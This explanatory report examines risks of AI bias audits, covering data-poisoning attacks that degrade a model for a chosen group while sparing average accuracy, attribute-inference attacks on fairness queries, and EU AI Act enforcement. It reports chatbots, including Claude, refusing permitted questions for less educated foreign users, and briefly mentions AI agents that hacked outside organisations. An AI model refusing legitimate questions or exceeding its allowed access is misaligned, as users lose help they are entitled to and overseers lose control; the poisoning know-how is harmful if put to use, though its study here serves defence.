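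The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that, in NIST's results, false positive rates are often more than 100 times higher for the worst-served group than for the best-served, but absolute differences in performance between groups are often below 1%. Both can be true when error rates are low. If an algorithm falsely matches one group once in 100,000 comparisons and another once in 1,000, the second rate is 100 times higher, but the difference is only about 0.1 percentage points.

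That difference matters more as the number of comparisons grows. Even at the higher rate, a thief with one stolen phone would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of unlocking it. But if the police searched a database of 1.6 million faces, all from the same group as the person in their photograph, they could expect about 16 false matches for the first group and 1,600 for the second.

Such errors have already harmed people without any attacker. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the US linked to face recognition errors as of March 2026. It also describes how Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used the technology to look for shoplifters and wrongly confronted customers. Federal regulators found higher false positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities and banned the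 company from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

NIST publishes the kind of results that the misuse argument is about. They list each algorithm by name and show, for instance, how much more often it falsely matches East African faces than East European ones. To exploit them, an impostor would also need to know which algorithm protects a particular phone or door. Buyers can use the same results to choose a better product. In a 2019 study of 189 algorithms, NIST found that those with the smallest demographic gaps in database searches were also among the most accurate.

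### Worse answers for some users

Chatbots may also serve some people worse than others. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested three language models on 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. They put a short biography of the user before each question, or no biography for comparison. In one experiment, the biographies came in pairs that differed only in the user's education. These are the percentages of science questions that each model answered correctly:

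| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 percentage points for the less educated Iranian user, while GPT-4's hardly changed. Llama 3 did worse with every biography, including those of educated users, but on the questions about misconceptions it did better for the less educated Iranian user than with no biography. So a finding about which group one model serves worst may not hold for another model, or even for the same model on other questions.

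On the misconception questions, all three models were also significantly less accurate for users whose biographies suggested that English was not their first language. Accuracy fell most for a user who had little education as well.

Some of the missing correct answers were refusals. Across both sets of questions, Claude refused 10.9% of those from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of those asked without a biography. It refused some questions, including ones about nuclear power and women's health, that it answered correctly for other users. A wrong answer might leave someone with a false belief that a fraudster could exploit, while a refusal might send them to a less reliable source.

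The study did not test either possibility, because it involved no real users. Some of the biographies were also close to caricature, which may have exaggerated the effect. The companies have since replaced all three models, so the figures describe chatbots from 2024, not the ones people use now. The study's design is still relevant, because chatbots that retain information from earlier conversations may have as much detail about a user as these biographies contained.

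A fraudster would learn little from even a large and current gap. They would need to know which subjects the chatbot gets wrong for the people they want to deceive, and an average over 1,000 science questions doesn't show that.

### What a finding is worth to a predatory lender

In lending, it is easier to estimate how much an audit finding would help someone exploit a model's errors. Suppose that 100,000 creditworthy people apply to a bank, and an audit shows that the bank's model wrongly rejects 30% of a subgroup of 10,000 people and 10% of the other 90,000. The model therefore wrongly rejects 12,000 people, 3,000 of them in the subgroup. If a predatory lender advertises to all the creditworthy applicants, 12% of the people it reaches will have been wrongly rejected. If it advertises only to the subgroup, 30% will have been, so it needs about 3.3 advertisements to reach each such person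 instead of 8.3.

The narrower campaign also misses three quarters of the people the bank wrongly rejected. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the cost of reaching people. Suppose, to keep things simple, that every wrongly rejected person who sees the advertisement takes out a loan, and that the lender earns $100 from each loan before advertising costs:

| Cost of reaching one person | Profit from advertising to everyone | Profit from advertising to the subgroup |
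|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,100,000 | $290,000 |
| $11 | $100,000 | $190,000 |
| $20 | −$800,000 | $100,000 |
| $35 | −$2,300,000 | −$50,000 |

The finding changes the lender's best plan only if reaching someone costs between $10 and $30. Below $10, advertising to people outside the subgroup is profitable too, and above $30, no campaign makes money. The subgroup is most at risk between $12 and $30, because without the finding the lender would not advertise at all. So the audit would probably matter more to a lender who relies on phone calls or home visits than to one who buys cheap online advertisements.

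These figures overstate how well the targeting would work, because they assume that the lender can pick out the creditworthy people who applied to this bank. A campaign aimed at, say, young Blue people would also reach many who never applied for a loan. If only one person in ten in each audience were a creditworthy applicant, the hit rates would fall to 1.2% and 3%. The subgroup would still be 2.5 times as good a target, but the campaign would have to be much cheaper to make a profit.

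An honest lender could also use the finding. A credit union that offered ordinary loans to the 3,000 people in the subgroup would gain reliable customers and leave them better off. Publishing the finding could therefore bring the group better offers as well as worse ones, and it is hard to predict which would reach them first.

### What data brokers already sell

Companies that target vulnerable consumers have not needed a bias search, because data brokers sell lists of such people. Brokers collect personal information from many sources and sort people into marketing groups. In 2013, staff of the US Senate's commerce committee reported that brokers sold lists of groups with names such as "Rural and Barely Making It" and "Ethnic Second-City Strugglers". They warned that these lists would appeal to sellers of high-cost loans and other risky financial products.

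Some brokers have knowingly supplied criminals. In January 2021 the marketing company Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million to resolve a US criminal charge over its sale of millions of people's details to fraudsters who targeted the elderly. Its employees had used statistical models to pick out people likely to respond to the fraudsters' letters.

For most purposes, such a list is more useful than an audit finding. It contains names and addresses, while a finding describes a group, and the bank may have treated most people in that group correctly. A list can also show directly who is short of money or has responded to similar offers before.

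A bias search would be useful to a lender who already had a list of people the bank had refused, because it would add information about the bank's mistakes. Suppose that, besides the 100,000 creditworthy applicants, another 10,000 applied who would default, 1,000 of them in the subgroup, and that the bank correctly refused them all. Then 3,000 of the 4,000 refused applicants in the subgroup are creditworthy (75%), compared with 9,000 of the 18,000 outside it (50%). The lender would learn that refused applicants from the subgroup are more likely to repay than other refused applicants, even though their records with the bank look the same. This would be less useful to a fraudster who takes a fee in advance and doesn't care whether people can repay.

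### Why misuse of an audit would be hard to detect

The researchers who warn of this misuse do not report an actual case, and Cerreta and Costa's experiment did not use an audit. If someone used an audit against a disadvantaged group, the evidence would be hard to find.

Reading a public report is legal and leaves little trace. People who received the resulting loan advertisements would have no way of knowing why the lender chose them. An investigator who noticed that a lender was concentrating on one group could not easily tell whether it had read an audit, bought a list or already knew the neighbourhood. Only internal documents or a witness would be likely to show which.

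Databases of AI incidents are not much help either. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) drew on an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The monitor recorded 3,791 incidents between January 2024 and May 2025. It relies mostly on media coverage and publishes only short summaries, which the Commission found did not always contain enough detail to classify an incident. A journalist who exposed a predatory lender might never learn that an audit was involved, and even if the journalist reported it, a short summary could leave it out.

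The lack of a known case is therefore only weak evidence that misuse is rare. Researchers might get better evidence by comparing the advertisements a group receives before and after an audit names it, and checking whether similar groups that the audit does not name see the same change. They would need records of who received which advertisements, and even then a change could have another cause, such as publicity about the audit attracting honest lenders.

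### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

European law already prohibits some of this behaviour. Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI to exploit vulnerable people, and has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* break the ban down into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
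2. The system exploits a vulnerability that people have because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation.
3. The exploitation materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the exploitation, the change in behaviour and the harm. The lender need not have intended any of it. The Commission published the guidelines in February 2025, but they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

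The guidelines give an example close to predatory lending, in which an algorithm directs advertisements for predatory financial products at people who live in low-income postcodes and are in severe financial difficulty. The Commission considers this exploitation because desperation may make them more susceptible to the advertisements. If our lender used an AI system in the same way, the ban would probably apply.

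Using a published audit could easily fall outside it. A lender who reads about the subgroup in a newspaper and sends salespeople to its neighbourhood has not used an AI system, so this case does not meet the first condition. The bank's biased model is an AI system, but the lender does not operate it. It is less clear whether the case would meet the condition if the lender bought online advertisements and the platform's own AI decided who saw them.

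The second condition may also exclude the subgroup, because the ban does not protect every group that a bias search might find. It covers people made vulnerable by age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation", which the guidelines say can include extreme poverty, membership of an ethnic or religious minority, over-indebtedness and temporary unemployment. That list does not include women in general or people whom a bank has wrongly refused a loan, many of whom may have no financial problems beyond the refusal.

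Even if the subgroup qualifies, the guidelines do not treat ordinary advertising as exploitative in itself, so a clear and accurate offer of an expensive loan might not count as distorting anyone's behaviour. However, Article 5(1)(b) does not require a regulator to show that the lender appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, whereas the AI Act's more general ban on manipulation does. Serious financial loss can meet the fourth condition, and the Commission says that a loss most people could absorb may be significant for someone vulnerable.

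The bank could be at risk under the same article. According to the guidelines, a system that is biased by accident does not automatically exploit anyone. But its owner should count as exploiting people if it knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against those in a specific social or economic situation, knows that significant harm is likely and fails to take corrective measures. An audit can give a bank that knowledge, and therefore a strong reason to repair the model, but this might also tempt the bank not to commission an audit.

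Enforcement of Article 5 has barely begun, as the rules for it took effect only on 2 August 2026, 18 months after the bans themselves. Member states consulted for the Commission's 2026 report said they had too little practical experience to judge how well the bans worked. National authorities can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The highest fine for breaching Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

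Denmark was early to act. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced in September 2026 that the Danish digital agency had finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, which covered telemarketing among other industries. The agency enforces Article 5(1)(b) along with several other bans, so the inspections may not have concerned the exploitation of vulnerable people. The EU itself is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the first test of the rules, but it has nothing to do with lending or bias.

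## Making a model worse for a chosen group

An attacker who can add false records to a model's training data, or change the labels on real ones, can make the model perform worse for a group they choose. Researchers have done this in many experiments, mostly with standard data sets and fairly small models. None of the experiments described here used a bias search or an audit to choose the group, so they don't show that audits make these attacks easier.

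### How an attack can spare the average

The attacker usually wants the model to do much worse on one group and about as well as before on everyone else, so that its owner deploys it without noticing. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) measures success by target damage, which is the rise in the model's error rate on the chosen group, and collateral damage, which is the rise on everyone else. The ideal attack causes high target damage and low collateral damage with few false records.

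The effect on the model's overall accuracy follows from these two figures:

fall in overall accuracy = (group's share × target damage) + (everyone else's share × collateral damage)

Suppose a group makes up 2% of a bank's applicants, and poisoning raises the model's error rate on them from 10% to 60% without affecting anyone else. Overall accuracy falls by 0.02 × 50, or 1 percentage point, which the bank might attribute to chance. The same increase in errors for half of the applicants would lower overall accuracy by 25 points, and the bank would be unlikely to use the model.

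Studies differ in how much access they give the attacker. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, the attacker can add records but cannot see the real training data or alter the model. The attacker also has a separate sample of similar data and enough computing power to train a comparable model for practice. This could describe someone who plants false records on websites where a developer collects data. Other studies let the attacker see all the training data or change existing labels, which is more realistic for an insider or a contractor who labels the data. An outsider would find it much harder to tamper with a bank's own lending records than with data from the open web.

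### Early attacks on fairness

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, tried to widen the gap between a privileged and an unprivileged group, whereas earlier research on poisoning had mostly aimed to make models less accurate. They sought to lower the ratio of the unprivileged group's rate of favourable decisions to the privileged group's rate. Under the "four-fifths rule", a US guideline on employment discrimination, this ratio should be at least 0.8.

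In tests on synthetic data and on the COMPAS records of 6,167 offenders, the attack made the model less fair, with a more modest loss of accuracy. Results were steady when the attacker had full access to the model and its data, but an attacker who had to practise on a substitute model got erratic results once poisoned data passed about 20%. Accuracy then sometimes fell enough to reveal the attack.

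A wider gap does not always mean worse decisions for the disadvantaged group. In the synthetic data, the attack mainly gave privileged people favourable decisions they should not have received, and the model wrongly turned down fewer unprivileged people than before. In the COMPAS data, the model also wrongly denied favourable predictions to more unprivileged people.

Mehrabi and colleagues developed two types of attack and tested them on data about credit, reoffending and drug use, with sex as the protected attribute. The first type strengthens the statistical link between a person's sex and the model's decision, and lets the attacker choose how much accuracy to lose. The second places misleading records close to those of real people, which is faster and less conspicuous. The first type reduced fairness more than any other attack they compared, including one based on Solans and colleagues'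 method. An older attack designed only to reduce accuracy did that very well but was not good at making models unfair.

Jagielski and colleagues targeted narrower groups. One of their models used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For Black women who were high-school graduates, they added twice as many false records as there were real ones, and the model's accuracy on that group fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. Another model predicted gender from photographs of faces. Its accuracy on Latino and Middle Eastern people in one age band fell from 100% to 60%, although the test data may have included only a few such faces.

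The face model received only pixels, with no record of anyone's race or age, but omitting those attributes did not protect the group. The attacks also needed few false records. In one case, 29 in a training set of 7,000 images raised the error rate for a cluster of similar faces by 50 percentage points.

### The limits of automatic defences

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, no purely automatic method can reliably stop such attacks. Suppose the population divides into k separate groups, and the model's decisions about each group depend only on that group's training records. If there are n records in total, some attack with at most n/k false records is more likely than not to change what the model learns. With 10,000 records and 100 groups, that is at most 100 false records. The smallest group has at most 100 real records, since that is the average group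 size. Once the false records match or outnumber the real ones, an algorithm with no other information cannot distinguish them.

Real models don't fully meet these conditions, because what they learn about one group affects their decisions about others. In the experiments, some groups were hard to attack, and the model's accuracy never fell to zero for any group, even with twice as many false records as real ones. The proof also leaves out defences that involve people. Someone who examines a group's records, or tests the model on carefully labelled examples, may know which labels are right.

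Existing filters for poisoned data gave inconsistent results. One repeatedly discards the records that the model fits worst. It reduced the damage to one group from 48 percentage points to zero but increased the damage to another from 24 points to 26. Such a filter can fail when the model has already fitted the false records, because the model then fits the group's genuine records worst and the filter discards those instead. Another filter found every false record in an attack on the face data, but it removed a quarter of the training set, and damage to the target group fell only from 22 points to 19.

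### When severe damage is hard to hide

A more recent attack shows how hard it is to harm a large group secretly. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) proved that an attacker who can add unlimited false records can make a naive Bayes classifier, a simple type of model, decide by protected attribute alone, approving everyone in one group and refusing everyone in the other.

They then tested a practical version on the three data sets that Mehrabi and colleagues had used, with four types of model, again attacking fairness between the sexes. They measured unfairness as the gap between the sexes in false positive rates or in true positive rates, whichever was larger. When there were as many false records as real ones, this gap grew by 16 to 83 percentage points. In all 12 combinations of data and model, it grew more than under the older attacks they tested, and in four combinations it reached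 its maximum of 100 points.

At this strength, the attack reduced accuracy by between 4 and 42 percentage points, and by 27 on average, although the paper presents it as preserving overall performance. The combination that lost only 4 points also had the smallest increase in unfairness. A developer who checked only accuracy would probably have noticed most of these attacks, because men and women are both large groups and serious damage to either lowers the average.

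### Manipulating a fair ranking

An attacker can also disadvantage a group without changing the training data. Ghosh and colleagues attacked an image search engine that reordered its results to make them fairer. They altered photographs so that this step moved pictures of a chosen group up the list, and they needed no access to the engine's models or training data.

The attack had almost no effect on the relevance of the search results, so users who wanted pictures that matched their search would have had no reason to complain. An auditor might have found the problem by counting how often each demographic group appeared near the top, provided that humans had recorded the demographics, since the altered photographs could also mislead software.

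### Missed pneumonia in chest X-rays

In the most detailed study of how attacks affect different demographic groups, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained models to detect signs of pneumonia in a collection of 26,684 chest X-rays. The attacker wants the model to miss pneumonia in one group of patients, and needs access only to the labels, not the images. Automated tools and disagreements between doctors already cause labelling errors in medical data, so a few more added by an attacker might not arouse suspicion.

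The researchers attacked 17 groups one at a time: two sexes, five age bands and the ten combinations of sex and age. For each group, they relabelled 0%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its pneumonia cases as healthy in the data used to train and tune the model. They left the test data unchanged so they could see how many real cases the model missed.

To compare groups, they calculated a vulnerability score, ν. At each strength r, from 0 to 1, they took the group's false negative rate minus the rate for all patients. They then fitted a curve to these differences:

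difference = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α − νr))

Here α sets the curve's starting point and ν sets how steeply it rises. A positive score means that the group falls further behind the average as the attack gets stronger. A negative one means that it doesn't. These were the scores of the groups under attack:

| Age | Both sexes | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | – | 3.59 | 3.91 |
| 0–20 | 3.85 | 3.16 | −0.18 |
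| 20–40 | 3.11 | 2.19 | 1.24 |
| 40–60 | 0.94 | 2.22 | 2.30 |
| 60–80 | 2.54 | 2.17 | 2.72 |

The table omits patients over 80, because there were too few of them for reliable results.

When the researchers attacked males aged 0–20, the damage spread to females of that age, who scored 2.45. An attack on the young females affected the young males, who scored 1.99, more than the females themselves. Damage also spread between neighbouring age bands, probably because the model learns from anatomical features that similar patients share. In attacks that targeted sex alone, damage did not spread to the other sex. When the researchers attacked women, men's results improved relative to the average.

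The poisoned models were also biased on X-rays from two other collections, of 191,023 and 230,711 images, where women's scores were 3.18 and 3.12. The high score for patients aged 0–20 disappeared, but those collections contained no children, so they could not be used to test whether the models would miss pneumonia in children.

The scores measure how quickly a gap opens, not how many patients the model misses. The ranking of the sexes also depends on the type of model. Women scored higher with the main model, but men scored higher with the other two that the researchers tried (4.31 against 3.70, and 5.48 against 3.46). The ranking by age was more stable, with patients aged 0–20 the most vulnerable and those aged 40–60 the least in all three models.

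Whether smaller groups are more vulnerable depends on how the score is defined. Smaller groups were much more vulnerable under two other versions the researchers considered, but the version they chose showed no significant relationship between group size and vulnerability. Scores for small groups can also mislead. Patients over 80 scored only 0.89 even though their false negative rate was very different from the average, and the score for females aged 0–20 comes from only 137 test images, not all of which showed pneumonia. The study did not cover race or type of health insurance.

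### Whether a bias search would help the attacker

An attacker may have no particular victim in mind and want to do as much harm as possible with few false records. A bias search would help this attacker only if the group that a model serves worst is also the easiest to attack, and the evidence mostly suggests that it isn't.

A bias search would not have picked out the most vulnerable age group in the X-ray study or the demographic group that was easiest to attack in Jagielski and colleagues' face data. In the X-ray study, that group was patients aged 0–20, and nothing suggests that the model performed poorly on them beforehand. Even after the researchers had relabelled half of the group's pneumonia cases, its false negative rate was about 4 percentage points below the average. With 75% relabelled, it was 5 points above, and neither difference was statistically significant. In the face data,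 the model had been 100% accurate on the group before the attack.

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, studied the question across many more groups. They trained a model on census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and defined 4,338 groups of lower earners by up to three attributes, such as occupation and education. For each group, they estimated how many false records it would take to make the model wrong about at least half of the members.

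How easy a group was to attack depended on how much worse the model would have to fit the original data to get the group wrong. A few false records were enough if the model could misjudge the group while still being right about nearly everyone else, but if it also had to misjudge similar people outside the group, their genuine records counteracted the false ones. Neither the group's size nor the model's existing accuracy on it was strongly correlated with how easy it was to attack.

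An audit would reveal little about how easily an attack could make the model worse for a particular group. The model classified two similarly sized groups of female clerical workers perfectly, but the attack needed false records equal to 2% of the training data (roughly 300) for those whom the census listed as "unmarried" and 7% (about 1,100) for those listed as "not in family".

There are some exceptions. In synthetic data, Rose and colleagues found that when a model was inaccurate overall, most groups were easy to attack. Solans and colleagues' attack had a larger effect on fairness when the two groups in the data were already further apart. An audit that reported poor results overall could therefore suggest that a model is easy to attack, but it would not show which groups are easiest to attack. Rose and colleagues studied only linear models, which separate people with a single straight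 boundary, so their results may not hold for more complex models.

In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) tested neural networks of different sizes in 1,626 poisoning experiments on census records, online comments and photographs of celebrities. The strongest attack they ran on all three datasets put false labels on two thirds of a group's training records. Average target damage from this attack was higher in the largest models than in the smallest, by 89% for the census records, 45% for the comments and 22% for the photographs. Larger models can memorise unusual cases, so they can learn a false rule about one group without changing their decisions about others.

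The difference between smaller and larger models was greatest for medium-sized groups. On one such group, 314 harmless comments that mentioned Buddhists, the attack reduced a very small language model's accuracy by 2 percentage points and a larger one's by 82. Even the larger models in this study are tiny compared with current chatbots, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues at that size.

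Gupta and colleagues also found that larger groups tended to suffer more damage, whereas Rose and colleagues found no strong relationship with size. But Gupta and colleagues poisoned the same proportion of each group, so larger groups received more false labels, while Rose and colleagues counted the false records needed to reach a fixed level of damage. That count would matter more to an attacker with a limited supply of false records.

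Such an attacker would learn more from practising on a substitute model than from an audit. Jagielski and colleagues did this by sorting similar inputs into clusters and attacking each cluster. The method needs no demographic labels, and it usually did more damage than attacks on groups defined by race, age, sex or education. Someone could in principle adapt a bias search to compare models before and after a practice attack, but none of these studies did so. The search would then measure the effects of poisoning, which a published audit of an ordinary model does not show.

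An audit might even show an attacker that poisoning is unnecessary. In 1,602 of Rose and colleagues' 4,338 groups, the model was already wrong about at least half of the members. The researchers excluded these groups because there was nothing left for the attack to achieve. Anyone who wanted to harm their members could exploit the existing errors.

### Subgroup audits as a defence

Subgroup audits are most useful for detecting attacks that barely change average accuracy. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 5,000 patients with pneumonia, 100 of whom belong to the targeted group, and the model normally misses 20% of cases. If poisoning raises that rate to 60% for the group, the overall rate rises to only 20.8%. But an auditor who checks the group separately will find that the model missed 60 of the 100 patients.

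Kulkarni and colleagues recommend such checks, although they call their attacks "undetectable", meaning that overall performance hardly changes. Chan and Tong also warn that their attack may go unnoticed if nobody monitors fairness for the targeted group. Bias searches can help further because the auditor does not have to guess which group the attacker chose. The audit won't show whether a gap comes from poisoning or ordinary bias, but the owner still learns which group's training records to examine.

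The defence depends on demographic data. If the hospital has not recorded age, it can't calculate a false negative rate for children. Missing data may hinder the attacker less because, as Kulkarni and colleagues note, models can predict a patient's demographics from an X-ray with high accuracy. A search that works without demographic labels, such as the Spotlight, might find the damaged group, but none of these studies tested one as a defence.

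Very small groups are also a problem because of the false discoveries described earlier. If the hospital's test data contain only ten pneumonia patients from the group, a false negative rate of 60% means six missed cases, which would be striking in a single group chosen in advance but could easily be a fluke in a search through thousands. An attacker who knew the minimum group size that a search considers could also choose a group below it, in which case the audit's settings would be more useful to the attacker than its findings. Gupta and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring because their attacks had little effect on the smallest groups of comments and photographs, but Jagielski and colleagues did serious damage to clusters with only a few dozen training records.

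Auditors can also miss an attack by making the wrong comparison. If a model is better than average for a group, moderate poisoning can bring the group down to the average, and auditors looking for gaps will then find none. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that a well-resourced attacker could aim for this result. To catch it, auditors would need to compare the model with an earlier one trained on trustworthy data. The choice of measure also affects whether they detect an attack. When the researchers relabelled 75% of women's pneumonia cases, the false negative rate for women rose significantly, but there was no significant change in their AUC, the measure of ranking quality used in some bias searches.

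Finally, the audit needs correct test labels. If the attacker has also relabelled all of the group's pneumonia cases as healthy in the test data, a model that clears all of those patients appears perfectly accurate on them. The auditor cannot calculate the group's false negative rate, because its test data no longer include any positive cases. If the attacker relabelled only a random half of the cases, the auditor could still estimate the rate from the other half. A hospital can guard against this by having doctors who did not help prepare the training data label a separate set of X-rays from each group. That is expensive, and it works only for the groups that the hospital thinks to include.

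## Revealing who belongs to a group

An audit can reveal which group a person belongs to. To compare how a model treats people of different races, someone has to know each person's race, and the results can let others infer it. An employer, landlord or government that learns a person's religion, disability or sexuality can use that information against them, even if no model treats the group badly.

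### Working out one person's group from two answers

Some lenders are not allowed to use race in credit decisions but still have to prove that those decisions do not discriminate. Institutions in this position often have a compliance team hold people's protected attributes, which the developers who build the model never see. The developers can send the team a model and ask how fair it is. Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022) proved in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* that the answers can reveal the protected attributes to the developers.

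Suppose the test data cover ten people, seven in group A and three in group B. The developers ask for the parity gap, which is A's approval rate minus B's. Their model approves four people in A and one in B, so the gap is 4/7 − 1/3, or about 0.24. They then change the model's decision about one person, Sam, from reject to accept, and ask for the gap again. It rises by 1/7 to 0.38 if Sam is in group A, and falls by 1/3 to −0.10 if Sam is in group B. The developers can therefore infer Sam's group from the direction of the change, and the number of people in that group from its size.

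The developers already have everyone's other details and know whose decision they changed, so they don't need to break into anything. The two models are almost equally accurate, which gives the compliance team little reason to be suspicious. Reporting the size of the gap without its sign helps only slightly, because the developers can still sort people into two groups and can usually tell which is which from the groups' sizes or from one person whose race they know.

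The proof concerns a comparison of two groups, but an audit that reports results for intersectional subgroups could reveal several of a person's attributes at once. If only Sam's decision has changed and the approval rate for Black women under 25 changes, the developers learn that Sam is a Black woman under 25.

### Recovering everyone's group

With enough questions, the developers can work out everyone's group. Let hᵢⱼ be model i's decision about person j, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The parity gap for model i is then

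gapᵢ = hᵢ₁v₁ + hᵢ₂v₂ + … + hᵢₙvₙ

where vⱼ is 1/N_A if person j is in group A and −1/N_B if they are in group B, and N_A and N_B are the sizes of the groups. The developers know every decision and every gap, so the only unknowns are the n values of v. If they ask about n models, and no model's list of decisions is a weighted sum of the others, they can solve the equations and read off everyone's group.

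Developers need far fewer questions to expose who belongs to each group when one group is small, because nearly all the unknowns then have the same value and they only need to find the exceptions. Hamman and colleagues did this with compressed sensing, a technique for reconstructing a list of mostly zeros from a small number of measurements. The number of questions grows in proportion to N_B × log(n/N_B), where n is the total number of people and N_B is the size of the smaller group. For 10,000 people, that expression is about 460 if the smaller group has 100 members and about 3,500 if it has 5,000, though the actual number of questions is some multiple of these figures.

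Hamman and colleagues tested the method on census records of 100 people, about a tenth of them Black and the rest white. They trained a model to predict income, then made variants of it by adding small random amounts to its predictions. With answers about 40 variants, they identified everyone's race. With answers about 25, their accuracy averaged over the two races was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. For 1,000 people, they needed 400 answers to identify everyone's race.

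A company's own developers can carry out this attack, as can a company that sends its models to an outside auditor. Someone who only reads a published audit can't, because they don't choose which models the auditor tests. Limiting the number of questions would protect most people, but two questions are enough to expose one person. The compliance team could also test the models on people whose records the developers have never seen, although those people might be less representative of the model's users.

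### Comparing a model before and after a repair

An audit that finds bias should lead to a repair, but the repair can also reveal which group people belong to. The before-and-after attack in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, mentioned earlier, works because a repair tends to move the model's scores in different directions for different groups. The change in a person's score is therefore a clue to their group.

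The researchers trained small image classifiers on photographs of faces. They made the models biased by using nine times as many pictures of one gender as of the other, then repaired them. The attacker saw only the models' scores. This table shows how often the attacker correctly inferred a person's gender, when guessing would be right about half the time:

| Data set and task | Biased model only | Repaired model only | Both models |
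|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smiling or not | 56.5% | 47.5% | 75.2% |
| UTKFace, white or not | 66.0% | 57.0% | 77.3% |
| FairFace, white or not | 51.9% | 49.6% | 53.4% |

In all three cases, an attacker could learn less from the repaired model alone than from the biased one, but more from the two together than from either. When the researchers targeted race instead of gender, an attacker who compared the two models was 64% accurate on UTKFace and 66% accurate on FairFace.

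An attacker could obtain both sets of scores by querying an online service regularly and waiting for a repair. They could also prompt a repair by reporting the bias, since the law may then require the owner to fix it. The audit finding would be true, but the attacker would use it only to make the owner change the model.

These attacks probably gain an attacker little in practice, because anyone who has a photograph of a face can usually guess the person's gender. A similar leak would matter more for a trait the attacker can't see, such as a disability, but the experiments did not test such a trait. The owner can block the comparison by never publishing the biased model's scores, though this is too late for a model already in use.

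Researchers have also studied whether repairs make membership inference easier. Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which can be sensitive if, for example, everyone in the data had the same disease. The findings conflict. An earlier study by Hongyan Chang and Reza Shokri, mostly of decision trees, found that repaired models leaked more. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* found that repaired image classifiers leaked less. On CelebA, the repair lowered the accuracy of a standard attack from 59.8% to 53.2%, and an attack that compared the original and repaired models reached only 60.6%.

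*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the results differ. The researchers tested five kinds of repair on six real data sets, including COMPAS and law school admissions records, and found that no repair consistently raised or lowered the risk. A repair that imposes fairness limits during training protected people best when the model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but did poorly with single trees and neural networks.

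The smallest subgroups were the most exposed, with or without a repair. Suleymanov and colleagues attribute this to how much the model learns from each record. A person in a subgroup of 20 provides 5% of the model's information about that subgroup, compared with 0.05% for a person in a subgroup of 2,000. Removing the first person's record changes the model's predictions more, so its presence is easier to detect.

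An attacker who is right only 53% of the time overall might still be nearly certain about a few people. Purkait, Brighton and Keuleers (2025), in *Exposing Hidden Vulnerabilities*, examined attacks that must produce very few false alarms, using three data sets on law students, bank customers and the COMPAS defendants. They found that standard attacks underestimate how much repaired models leak, especially about sensitive subgroups, and that comparing people only with others in their own subgroup makes the attack stronger. In the experiments on faces, by contrast, even the attack that compares two models identified at most 2.9% of the people in the training data when allowed one false alarm per 1,000 people outside it.

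### Hiding individuals with random noise

The usual defence is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an answer can reveal about any one person. Imagine two versions of the test data that differ only in Sam's group. The compliance team adds random noise to its answers so that, for every possible answer,

Pr(answer if Sam is in A) ≤ e^ε × Pr(answer if Sam is in B)

and the same holds with A and B exchanged. The team chooses ε, and a smaller value means more noise and more privacy. Suppose the developers start out thinking that Sam is equally likely to be in either group. If ε is 1, the answers can make them at most 73% sure. If ε is 5, they could become 99% sure, so the guarantee is worth little.

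The simplest way to choose the amount of noise is to assume the worst case. If a group has only two members, moving one of them to the other group can change the parity gap by about 0.5. Noise that covers this case hides Sam's group in any data set, but it usually makes the answer useless. Hamman and colleagues therefore used smooth sensitivity, which adapts the noise to the actual sizes of the groups. Noise based only on the real data could reveal something about that data, so the method also considers other possible data sets. It gives less weight to data sets that would require more people to change groups.

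The table shows the median size of the error in one answer when ε is 1, calculated from Hamman and colleagues' formulas.

| Size of the smaller group | Worst-case noise | Smooth sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people out of 1,000 | 35 percentage points | 79 percentage points |
| 100 people out of 1,000 | 35 percentage points | 7 percentage points |
| 1,000 people out of 10,000 | 35 percentage points | 0.7 percentage points |

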